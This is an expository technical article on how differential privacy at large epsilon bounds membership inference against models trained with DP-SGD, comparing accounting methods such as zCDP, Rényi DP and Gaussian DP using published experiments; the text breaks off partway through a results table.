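# Privacy leakage under relaxed differential privacy: membership inference and record reconstruction at large epsilon

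## What does differential privacy promise about a trained model?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the output of a computation on personal data can depend on any one record. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and it has since become the standard formal protection for machine learning models trained on confidential data.

Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to read chest X-rays, then shares the network, but not the X-rays, with other hospitals. Training fits the network's weights to the X-rays, and a network with millions of weights can memorise unusual examples. A stranger who studies the network might then do two kinds of harm.

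An attacker could use a hospital's trained network to harm a patient in two ways. The first is membership inference, in which the attacker normally has the patient's record already and tries to learn whether the hospital trained on it. If the hospital trained only on patients from its tuberculosis clinic, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. The second is reconstruction, in which the attacker starts without the patient's X-ray and tries to rebuild it, exactly or approximately, from the network. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) names the two as separate threats to models that learn from medical images or financial records. The distinction matters because an attacker may be able to detect that a record was in the data without being able to rebuild it.

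### The definition

A training algorithm $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every pair of adjacent datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Adjacent datasets differ in one record. The set $S$ can stand for anything an attacker might look for in the finished model, such as "the model is more than 99% confident about this patient's X-ray". With the patient's record included, the probability of that outcome is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would be without the record, plus $\delta$. The formula also holds with the two datasets swapped, so the same limit applies to leaving the record out.

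The factor e^epsilon grows exponentially, so the effect of a large epsilon is easy to underestimate. The factor is about 1.1 at an epsilon of 0.1, 2.7 at 1, and nearly 3,000 at 8. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000 without the patient's record, then, ignoring delta, adding the record can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in 10,000 at an epsilon of 1, and to about 30% at an epsilon of 8.

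The probabilities come from random noise that the algorithm adds. DP is therefore a property of the training procedure, and inspecting one finished model cannot establish it.

Delta allows for rare failures, but it has to be small. An algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability delta, and otherwise outputs nothing, satisfies the definition with an epsilon of zero. If delta were one over the number of records, this algorithm would still expose one person on average. For this reason, *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule of thumb that delta should be smaller than one over the size of the dataset.

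The choice of what counts as "one record" matters for the hospital. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about three and a half per patient. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, train private models on it and call two datasets neighbours if they differ in exactly one entry, so the guarantee protects each image rather than each patient. A patient with five images gets a weaker guarantee, because removing that patient from the dataset takes five single-image changes. Under pure DP, where delta is zero, an epsilon of 2 per image becomes 10 for that patient.

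A smaller ambiguity is also whether "differ" means adding or removing a record, or replacing one. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, use the add-or-remove version and note that the versions often imply each other up to a constant factor. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so its epsilon can be up to twice the add-or-remove epsilon.

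The guarantee holds no matter what the attacker already knows. The inequality applies to every adjacent pair of datasets, including the hospital's actual data and the same data minus one patient. An attacker who has unlimited computing power, the training code and every record except that patient's is called the informed adversary. Even against this attacker, the probability of any given output differs by at most the permitted amount depending on whether the data include the patient. De and colleagues describe this as protection against an attacker with arbitrary side knowledge.

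Differential privacy limits only how much a person's inclusion in the training data can affect the model. It does not prevent someone from using general patterns the model has learned to infer things about a person. If a network correctly associates a shadow on the lung with disease, anyone who holds a patient's X-ray can use the network to guess that patient's diagnosis, whether or not the patient was in the training data.

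### How DP-SGD works

Neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm draws a small batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which gives the direction to move the weights to reduce the error on that example. It then moves the weights a small distance in the average direction. DP-SGD, the standard private method, changes two parts of this procedure.

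1. Sample a batch at random, with each example entering independently with probability $q$.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately, and if it is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$. This is clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size $B$, update the weights, and repeat.

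In symbols, with weights $w$, step size $\eta$, gradients $g_i$ and a standard Gaussian vector $\xi$, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \min\left\{1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right\} g_i + \sigma C\, \xi\right).$$

Gradients are clipped because they have no maximum length. A mislabelled X-ray might produce a gradient fifty times as long as those of other examples, and no sensible amount of noise would hide it. After clipping, adding or removing any one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most $C$, which noise on the scale of $C$ can hide. This bound no longer holds if examples influence each other before clipping. Mokhtari and colleagues point out that this rules out batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch.

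Two properties of DP extend the guarantee from individual training steps to the trained model. The first is post-processing, which means that further computation on a private output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. The second is composition, which means that privacy losses accumulate when several private computations use the same data. Under the basic composition rule, their epsilons and deltas add up.

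Training takes thousands of steps, so the basic rule gives very large totals. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Suppose each image enters a batch with probability $q = 0.005$, training runs for 20,000 steps, and the noise gives an epsilon of 1 to the images in a batch. Because each image is absent from most steps, the epsilon per step falls to $\ln(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1))$, which is about 0.0086 here. Over 20,000 steps, this still adds up to an epsilon of 171, which is a worthless guarantee.

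The sum is too pessimistic, however. It assumes that every step leaks the maximum in the same direction, whereas in fact some steps point towards the record's presence and some away from it, and these partly cancel. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, give the formula for "advanced composition", which takes account of this. For $k$ steps that each cost $\varepsilon_0$, the total is

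$$\varepsilon_0\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\varepsilon_0\left(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1\right).$$

With a delta of $10^{-5}$, the same run now has an epsilon of about 7.3 (ignoring the small delta that each Gaussian step adds). The leading term grows with the square root of the number of steps. Privacy accounting, which calculates epsilon from the noise, sampling rate and number of steps, has since become tighter still, partly through variants of the definition such as zCDP and Rényi DP.

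The privacy accounting is reliable only if its assumptions match the code. Modi and colleagues note that many implementations shuffle the data and split it into batches, because this is more convenient than independent sampling, but still apply the formula for independent sampling. The resulting epsilon is a heuristic estimate rather than a proven bound.

### Why accuracy costs epsilon

Training adds noise to every coordinate of the gradient, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. The length of the average clipped gradient never exceeds $C$. With a million weights, a batch of 4,096 and a $\sigma$ of 9.3, the noise is more than twice as long as the longest average gradient that clipping permits. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) matches this $\sigma$ to an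 epsilon of 1 on CIFAR-10, so it is not an extreme choice.

The trainer can reduce the noise or take more steps so that the errors average out, but both raise epsilon. Larger batches dilute the noise but also raise epsilon, because each example takes part more often.

Training with differential privacy lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10. De and colleagues trained networks of up to 40 layers from scratch, with no other data, and reached 81.4% accuracy at an epsilon of 8. The previous best was 71.7% at 7.5, and another group soon raised the figure to 82.5%. At an epsilon of 1, De and colleagues reached only 56.8%. The same 40-layer design exceeds 95% without privacy. These epsilons also exclude the many trial runs used to choose the settings, as De and colleagues acknowledge, so the total privacy loss of the project was higher.

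An accuracy above 80% required an epsilon near 8 in 2022 and now requires about 3. Tang and colleagues achieved the lower epsilon by first training the network on computer-generated abstract images. These contain nobody's data, so training on them does not add to epsilon.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues, from scratch | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
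| Tang and colleagues, generated images first | 72.3% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 85.3% |

More recent work has improved the optimiser itself. In *FIBER*, Dm, Do and colleagues (2026) filter the noisy gradients over time and correct the optimiser's step sizes for the remaining noise. They report better results than earlier private optimisers at the same privacy level on several image and language benchmarks. The filter uses only gradients that already carry the noise, so it counts as post-processing and leaves epsilon unchanged.

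Pretraining on real public photographs improves accuracy far more. De and colleagues reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1 after pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But both datasets consist of everyday objects, and it is less clear that a hospital would benefit as much. Mokhtari and colleagues tested this on EyePACS, a set of retinal images for grading diabetic eye disease, using AUC, a measure of ranking on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored 69.3 at an epsilon of 1, 79.2 at 3 and 80.8 at 8, against 83.6 without privacy. Most of the gain came between 1 and 3. A larger epsilon permits better accuracy, but the gain can be small. On CheXpert, one of their models trained without public data improved only from 78.2 to 79.7 as epsilon rose from 1 to 8.

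Some early attempts on harder tasks used much larger epsilons. Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* (2022) describes ImageNet runs with 56% to 58% accuracy and epsilons between 67,000 and 980 million. Larger batches and longer training reduced epsilon by a factor of more than ten thousand with no loss of accuracy, but even an epsilon of 67,000 provides no useful guarantee in practice.

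### What the attacker sees, and how to score an attack

Attackers differ in how much they can observe. The most privileged see every intermediate model during training, as a hospital might when training a model jointly with other hospitals. Others see only the final weights, as anyone who downloads a published model does. The weakest can only send inputs and read the predictions, which may include confidence scores or just the chosen label.

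The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes the strongest of these attackers, one who sees every intermediate model. De and colleagues point out that their epsilon would therefore allow them to release all the intermediate models along with the last one. By post-processing, the guarantee also holds for attackers who see less. The true leakage to them may be much smaller, but the standard calculation doesn't account for that. Modi and colleagues think it is usually realistic to assume that attackers see only the final model, and observe that a trainer can often ensure this by not publishing intermediate models. They also distinguish attackers who can only plant an unusual input in the training data from those who can dictate the gradient an example produces, a much stronger and often unrealistic power.

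Researchers score a membership attack by running it on records that were in the training set (members) and records that were not (non-members). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Membership advantage is TPR minus FPR, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. If an attack labels 300 of 1,000 members and 100 of 1,000 non-members as members, its TPR is 0.3, its FPR is 0.1 and its advantage is 0.2.

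An advantage of 0.02 might mean that an attack does slightly better than a coin toss on everyone, or that it identifies 2% of members with near certainty and nobody else, which would be much worse for those 2%. Both TPR and FPR therefore need reporting. Because "the attack answers *member*" is one of the outcomes $S$ in the definition of DP, TPR can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times FPR, plus $\delta$.

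### Two senses of "relaxed"

Changing the definition of differential privacy can relax its guarantee. Allowing a delta above zero does this, as do the later definitions zCDP and Rényi DP. Jayaraman and Evans stress that the actual privacy depends on the noise, not on the method of analysis. A tighter analysis lets the trainer reach the same epsilon with less noise, and therefore with less privacy.

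Other changes to the definition narrow what it covers. Some methods protect only the labels of the training examples. Rao and colleagues instead protect the images and treat the labels as public. Their CIFAR-10 accuracies are higher than those in the table above, but the two sets are not comparable because their guarantee is weaker. Their proof also has a gap. It treats the gradient computation as post-processing of noisy outputs, but that computation uses the original image a second time, without noise, so it is doubtful that even the narrower guarantee holds as stated.

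The other sense of "relaxed" is keeping the same definition but allowing a larger epsilon. Jayaraman and Evans cite an early system for private deep learning whose epsilon was proportional to the number of weights, and so could reach a few million. The ImageNet runs are also relaxed in this sense, as is a model with an epsilon of 8, though to a much smaller degree. Many models are relaxed in both senses. De and colleagues, for example, reached their 81.4% with an epsilon of 8 and Rényi accounting. Jayaraman and Evans found no consensus on the value above which epsilon is no longer meaningful in practice.

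## What does a large epsilon allow an attacker to do?

One way to judge an epsilon is to calculate how well the best possible membership attack could do at that value. The attacker is the informed adversary, who must decide from the finished model whether the hospital trained on a particular patient's data.

### The best possible guess

DP caps the true positive rate, as noted above. Applying the definition to the answer *non-member* gives a matching limit on the share of non-members that the attack gets right:

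$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad 1-\text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\text{TPR}) + \delta.$$

An attack can go wrong by accusing a non-member, at rate FPR, or by missing a member, at rate 1 − TPR. Rearranging the two inequalities and adding them gives

$$\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR}) \ge \frac{2(1-\delta)}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

If the patient is equally likely to be in or out of the data, the attack's accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates. It can therefore be at most

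$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+\delta}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

| Epsilon | Best accuracy at even odds | Fewest mistakes in 100,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47,502 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26,894 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1,799 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 34 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5 |

A delta of $10^{-5}$ changes the attacker's accuracy by less than one guess in 100,000. Most of the protection is gone by an epsilon of 4. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, call the theoretical guarantee "essentially vacuous" once epsilon reaches about 7.

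### Successive bounds on advantage

Most papers state the limit in terms of membership advantage, which is TPR minus FPR. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli et al., 2017) set up the experiment that most later work uses. A trainer fits a model to a random sample from a population. A coin toss then decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the population, and the attacker guesses which.

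Yeom and colleagues proved that under pure DP the advantage is at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$. Subtracting FPR from both sides of TPR ≤ $e^{\varepsilon}$FPR gives an advantage of at most $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$FPR, and replacing FPR with its maximum, 1, gives the bound. That last step makes the bound loose, because an attack with an FPR of 1 labels everyone a member and has no advantage. Since no advantage can exceed 1, the bound is useless when epsilon is above ln 2, or about 0.69.

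Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, started from the same inequality but used the fact that TPR cannot exceed 1. This gives a limit of $1-e^{-\varepsilon}+\delta e^{-\varepsilon}$, which stays below 1 however large epsilon becomes. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Does Not Bound Membership Inference*, used the limits on both kinds of error and obtained

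$$\text{advantage} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

This is the accuracy limit on a different scale (twice the accuracy, minus one). Their proof assumes the attacker also knows all the other training records, so the limit holds for attackers who know less. In *Bounding Membership Inference*, Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) derive the same limit in another way and show that no tighter one can be proved from the algorithm's epsilon and delta alone.

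At an epsilon of 0.1, the three bounds on the attacker's advantage are 0.105, 0.095 and 0.050, so the tightest is about half the other two. At 1, the oldest bound is useless and the other two are 0.63 and 0.46. At 8, those two are 0.9997 and 0.9993, so the tighter bound no longer helps.

All of these bounds assume that members and non-members come from the same population. Humphries and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which this assumption fails. If every training image is bright and every other image is dark, an attacker can identify the members without using the model. They also trained networks on artificial data in which non-members had the opposite labels to members. Two standard attacks reached an advantage close to 1 at an epsilon of 0.1, but close to 0 when the researchers split the same data at random.

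The paper's title overstates the result, though. The attacks worked because the network had learned a labelling rule that all the members shared. It would have learned the same rule if any one member had been left out, and DP does not guarantee that such a rule stays hidden. The practical warning is still valid, because an attacker who knows that a hospital trained its model only on local patients can rule out most people in the world as members before looking at it.

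### When members are rare

Even odds are generous to the attacker. Suppose instead that an attacker has a list of 1,000 people and knows that one of them, but not which, was in the training data. The odds for each person start at 1 to 999. By Bayes' rule, an answer of *member* multiplies those odds by TPR divided by FPR, and pure DP caps that ratio at $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the prior probability of membership is $p$, the attack's precision, meaning the share of its accusations that are correct, is therefore at most

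$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}\,(1-p)/p}.$$

Thudi and colleagues prove a cap on the precision of membership inference, which is the share of records the attacker labels as members that are members. The cap holds for any prior probability of membership, assuming that records enter the training set independently. If one candidate record in 1,000 is a member, the cap is 0.27% at an epsilon of 1, 5.2% at 4, 75% at 8 and 96% at 10.

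At an epsilon of 4, an attack with 98.2% accuracy finds the one member among 1,000 candidates 98% of the time, but it also accuses about 18 of the 999 others, so only about one accusation in 19 is correct. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) concludes that advantage "grossly overestimates the privacy threat" when members are rare. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly reports that the precision of LiRA, a leading attack, was often well below 100% when at most 10% of candidates were members and the attacker had to set the decision threshold using stand-in models.

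A low prior does not make a large epsilon safe. At an epsilon of 8, one answer could raise the attacker's confidence from 0.1% to 75%. Many attackers also start with better information than a list of 1,000 names. For instance, they may know that the patient visited the clinic.

The trainer can sometimes lower the prior by collecting more records than the model needs and training on a random subset, as Thudi and colleagues suggest. If each record has a 1% chance of selection and epsilon is 2, an attacker who doesn't know which records were selected can be at most 6.9% sure that a given record was used. The drawback is that the model learns from far less data.

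When delta is above zero, precision has no fixed cap. Thudi and colleagues show this with a single-weight model trained for one noisy step at an epsilon of 1 and a delta of $10^{-5}$. The target record, if present, lowers the weight by 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 4. The attacker guesses *member* only if the weight falls below a threshold. As the threshold drops, precision climbs towards 100%, whereas pure DP at the same epsilon would cap it at 73%. But by the Gaussian formula in the next part, precision exceeds 73% only when the attack detects about one member in 10,000 or fewer.

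### Why a single pair overstates the risk

The limits so far describe the worst algorithm that satisfies a given epsilon and delta. At an epsilon of 8, one such algorithm would publish the correct answer to "was this patient in the data?" with 99.97% probability, and the wrong answer otherwise. DP-SGD instead adds Gaussian noise, and most of the outputs it could produce are only weak evidence about any one patient.

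*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes the difference with a trade-off curve. For each false positive rate $\alpha$, the curve gives the smallest share of members that any attack must miss. If only one $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair is known for an algorithm, the curve consists of straight lines set by the same two inequalities that gave the accuracy limit.

Gaussian DP instead uses a smooth curve that comes from a guessing game. The attacker sees one number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and must guess whether the distribution's mean is 0 (the patient is absent) or $\mu$ (the patient is present). An algorithm satisfies $\mu$-Gaussian DP if attacking it is at least as hard as winning this game.

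The best strategy in the game is to answer *member* whenever the number exceeds some threshold. Moving the threshold trades false accusations against missed members, and the best results are

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})+\mu\right), \qquad \text{accuracy at even odds} = \Phi(\mu/2),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Accuracy peaks when the threshold lies halfway between the two means. Dong and colleagues regard a $\mu$ of 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically non-private, since at 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%.

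An algorithm that satisfies $\mu$-Gaussian DP satisfies a whole range of ordinary guarantees at once. For each epsilon, the matching delta is the largest value that TPR − $e^{\varepsilon}$FPR can take in the guessing game. The attacker reaches it by setting the threshold at $t = \varepsilon/\mu + \mu/2$, which gives

$$\delta = \Phi(\mu - t) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-t).$$

For an epsilon of 8 and a delta of $10^{-5}$, solving for $\mu$ gives 1.67. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) lists the same value. If a record is equally likely to be in the training data or not, an attacker's best accuracy at guessing which is then $\Phi(0.83)$, or about 80%. Epsilon and delta alone would allow 99.97%. The gap is just as wide for attackers who want to avoid false positives.

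| False positive rate | Highest TPR, knowing only (8, $10^{-5}$) | Highest TPR, Gaussian mechanism with the same pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 29.8% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 8% |
| 1% | 99.97% | 25% |
| 10% | 99.97% | 65% |

The gap exists because a Gaussian mechanism almost never leaks as much as its epsilon allows. When the patient is in the data, the typical output is about four times as likely as it would have been without the patient. The ratio exceeds $e^8$, or nearly 3,000, for fewer than 4 outputs in 100,000, but epsilon describes those rare outputs rather than the typical ones.

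If one of 1,000 candidates is a member, an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate would identify the member 8% of the time and wrongly flag one non-member on average. Its precision would be about 7%, while an epsilon of 8 seems to permit 75%.

No single pure epsilon matches the Gaussian curve. Measured by attack accuracy, the worked example is equivalent to a pure epsilon of about 1.4. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate is about 77 times as high, which corresponds to a pure epsilon of about 4.3, and this ratio keeps growing as the false positive rate falls. In *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela (2026) matched $\mu$ to pure epsilon using several measures of attack success, for epsilons up to 2. They suggest a $\mu$ of one fifth of the pure epsilon as a cautious general rule, or one third where rare events do not matter.

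The Gaussian curve also fits real training runs. Gomez and colleagues computed the exact trade-off curve for the CIFAR-10 run by De and colleagues that reached 81.4% accuracy at an epsilon of 8. The run used 2,000 steps, a $\sigma$ of 9.4 and a sampling rate of about 0.33, and it satisfies Gaussian DP with a $\mu$ of 1.57. (A summary table in the paper lists 1.3, but 1.57 agrees with its other figures.) A rough formula for long, noisy runs, $\mu \approx q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, where $q$ is the sampling rate and $T$ is the number of steps, gives nearly the same value. At a false positive rate of 10%, no attack on this run can detect more than 61% of members. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues expect a close Gaussian fit when $\sigma$ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps.

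Calculating these more reassuring numbers requires knowing the algorithm. Gomez and colleagues prove that, for any epsilon and any delta above zero, some algorithm satisfies (epsilon, delta)-DP but does not satisfy Gaussian DP for any finite $\mu$. One example is an algorithm that publishes every record with probability delta. A reader who knows only that a model has an epsilon of 8 therefore cannot conclude that attacks on it are at most 80% accurate.

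The accuracy an attacker can reach also depends on whether the protected unit is a record or a person. Dong and colleagues show that $\mu$ grows in proportion to the number of records a person contributes. In the worked example, a patient with five X-rays has a $\mu$ of about 8.3, which permits an attack accuracy of 99.998%.

### Bounds computed directly for DP-SGD

Researchers can also calculate how well the best attack can do directly from the training settings, without using epsilon. Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022) do this in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* for an attacker who sees every noisy gradient. They prove that the worst case reduces to telling apart a sequence of pure noise and a sequence of the same kind of noise with a fixed shift added at each step in which the target's record enters the batch. The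 attacker's largest possible advantage is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two sequences, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Researchers can estimate this distance by simulation.

For one DP-SGD setting with an epsilon of 4, the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues limits the attacker's advantage to about 0.36, while the conversion from epsilon gives a limit of about 0.97. These limits correspond to accuracies of 68% and 98%. The Gaussian curve gives a similar result to the first, since Gomez and colleagues list a $\mu$ of 0.92 for an epsilon of 4 and a delta of $10^{-5}$, which gives an advantage of about 0.35. Mahloujifar and colleagues define advantage for adding or removing a record. If the attacker must instead tell which of two records the trainer used, their bound doubles to about 0.72.

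A trainer who cares only about a particular attack can use such calculations to add less noise. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) sets the noise from a target such as a maximum advantage, and argues that setting it through epsilon and delta adds more noise than the target requires. A model trained with less noise leaks more, so using less is worthwhile only if the trainer chose the right target, since a few people can be badly exposed even when the advantage is low.

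### A vacuous guarantee is not a demonstrated leak

Every number in this section is an upper bound on an attacker's success. An algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same model satisfies DP at every epsilon, including 8. A proof of DP at a large epsilon therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack, but it isn't evidence that one exists either.

Erlingsson and colleagues point out that epsilon is only an upper bound on a model's privacy loss, and different analyses of the same model can give different bounds. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the loss, which is the idea behind privacy audits.

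An attack can reveal much less than epsilon permits. Erlingsson and colleagues attacked a simple classifier of shopping records trained with an epsilon of 100, which permits an essentially perfect attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, their attack found between 8% and 9% of members, while guessing would find 5%. But the attack only compared the model's error on each record with its average error in training, so a better attack might find many more.

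## Which relaxed definitions of differential privacy leak more?

Zero-concentrated DP (zCDP) and Rényi DP (RDP), which researchers call "relaxed" definitions, only add up the privacy loss of a long training run more accurately, and analysing a model with them does not make it leak more. Other relaxed definitions protect less. Some cover only labels or single records, and one lets an attacker rebuild a whole dataset at any epsilon above zero.

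### How the variants add up privacy loss

Under pure DP, k computations with an epsilon of $\varepsilon_0$ each have a total epsilon of $k\varepsilon_0$, and in general no smaller total can be proved. Steinke (2022) shows why in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, with an example that applies to a hospital publishing k counts. A patient adds one to every count, and the hospital adds random noise to each so that the epsilons add up to $\varepsilon$. If every published number is above its true count, the result is exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the patient as without, so the total epsilon cannot be smaller than $\varepsilon$.

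But this needs all k noise values to be positive, which happens with probability $2^{-k}$. For 20 counts, that is about one in a million. Pure DP has to cover even this outcome, whereas a definition with a small delta can ignore it. Advanced composition uses this, so its epsilon grows with roughly the square root of k when each step leaks little. If each step also has its own delta, the deltas add up.

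zCDP and RDP follow the privacy loss itself. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how much more likely that output is with the record than without it. Pure DP caps the loss at epsilon for every output. Gaussian noise allows no such cap, but it makes large losses very rare. If a record shifts a result by $\Delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss follows a normal distribution with mean $\rho = \Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and variance $2\rho$.

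Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, built zCDP around this pattern. They use the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$ averages the likelihood ratio after raising it to a power $\alpha$, called the order. A higher order gives more weight to the outputs that reveal the most. An algorithm $M$ satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if $D_\alpha(M(D)\,\|\,M(D')) \le \rho\alpha$ for all adjacent datasets $D$ and $D'$ and all orders $\alpha > 1$.

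*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) introduced RDP, which sets a separate limit at each order $\alpha$. An algorithm satisfies $(\alpha, \varepsilon_\alpha)$-RDP if the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ between its output distributions on any two neighboring datasets is at most $\varepsilon_\alpha$. At $\alpha = \infty$, this is pure DP. A trainer can track many orders during training and then use the one that gives the tightest privacy guarantee.

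Both quantities simply add up over training. After k steps, $\rho$ is k times as large, and so is $\varepsilon_\alpha$ at each order. The trainer then converts the total to an ordinary epsilon, for any chosen delta:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)} \quad\text{(zCDP)}, \qquad \varepsilon = \varepsilon_\alpha + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1} \quad\text{(RDP)}.$$

Epsilon grows with $\sqrt{k}$ while the total $\rho$ is small, because the square-root term dominates, and almost in proportion to k once $\rho$ is large and the first term dominates.

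Suppose an algorithm releases a sum 10,000 times, each time with Gaussian noise 100 times as large as the most that one record can change the sum. The table gives the epsilon that each method assigns to this algorithm at a delta of $10^{-5}$.

| Method | Epsilon for the same 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Basic composition | about 490 |
| Advanced composition | about 50 |
| zCDP or RDP | 5.3 |
| Exact Gaussian DP curve | 4.4 |

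Basic and advanced composition give loose bounds here because they need an epsilon and a delta for each step. Each delta has to be tiny, which makes its epsilon larger. Mironov points out that describing Gaussian noise by a single epsilon-delta pair leaves out most of what is known about it.

zCDP and RDP agree in this example because every step uses all the data. DP-SGD uses random batches, and there the order-by-order limits of RDP allow a more accurate calculation.

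### The experiment of Jayaraman and Evans

Jayaraman and Evans tested what happens when a trainer fixes epsilon and changes the accounting method. They used two datasets with 100 classes each, CIFAR-100 (small photographs) and Purchase-100 (shopping records). They trained a logistic regression model (a simple linear classifier) and a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units on each dataset. Every model had 10,000 training records and a delta of $10^{-5}$, and epsilon ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. For each epsilon, they calculated the noise using basic composition (which they call naive), advanced composition, zCDP and RDP. They trained each model five times.

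They then ran two membership attacks on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Shokri and colleagues' attack needs only the model's confidence scores. The attacker trains five "shadow" models to imitate the target, and then another network to recognise how such models respond to records they were trained on. Yeom and colleagues' simpler attack labels a record a member if the model's error on it is below the average training error, which the attacker has to know.

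The CIFAR-100 network was easy to attack. Trained without privacy, it classified all its training photographs correctly but only 16.8% of new ones, so an attacker could use its errors to identify members. At an epsilon of 1,000, the Shokri attack reached an advantage of 0.277 under RDP and 0.219 under zCDP, compared with 0.034 under naive composition and 0.002 under advanced composition. The Yeom attack reached 0.399 under RDP and slightly less under zCDP.

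The next table uses a stricter threshold for the Yeom attack, at which it misclassifies only 5% of non-members as members. The first number in each cell is the share of the non-private model's accuracy that the private model lost. The second is the number of exposed members, out of 10,000.

| Epsilon | Naive | Advanced | zCDP | RDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94%, 0 | 93%, 0 | 91%, 2 | 53%, 108 |
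| 100 | 91%, 0 | 93%, 0 | 52%, 98 | 32%, 205 |
| 1,000 | 36%, 131 | 71%, 74 | 22%, 211 | 24%, 269 |

These counts include only members that the attack found in all five runs, so random guessing would score about zero. A model that has lost 94% of its accuracy is right about 1% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so the zeros come from models that had learned almost nothing. Even the most exposed model in the table leaked far less than the network trained without differential privacy, which exposed 7,349 members at the same false positive rate.

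The pattern was the same on Purchase-100. At an epsilon of 1,000, a logistic regression under RDP lost 2% of its accuracy and exposed 566 members, while one under advanced composition lost 51% and exposed 145. Advanced composition did worse than naive composition at such large epsilons because its second term grows exponentially with the epsilon of each step.

Jayaraman and Evans found that the relaxed definitions let them train more accurate models at the same epsilon, but those models leaked more about their training data.

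### The reply: the noise decides

Erlingsson and colleagues accepted the measurements but disputed that the definitions caused the leakage. Reanalysing a model cannot change its privacy. In the experiment, the models labelled "RDP" had much less noise than those labelled "naive" at the same epsilon, which explains the difference in leakage.

They supported this by sorting the results by noise instead of by epsilon. They trained logistic regressions on Purchase-100 at five noise levels and computed epsilon for each model in three ways. Accuracy is relative to a model trained without differential privacy, and random guessing would give the attack a true positive rate of 5%.

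| Noise multiplier | Epsilon, naive | Epsilon, advanced | Epsilon, RDP | Accuracy | Attack TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136.67 | 4.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 1.9% | 5% |
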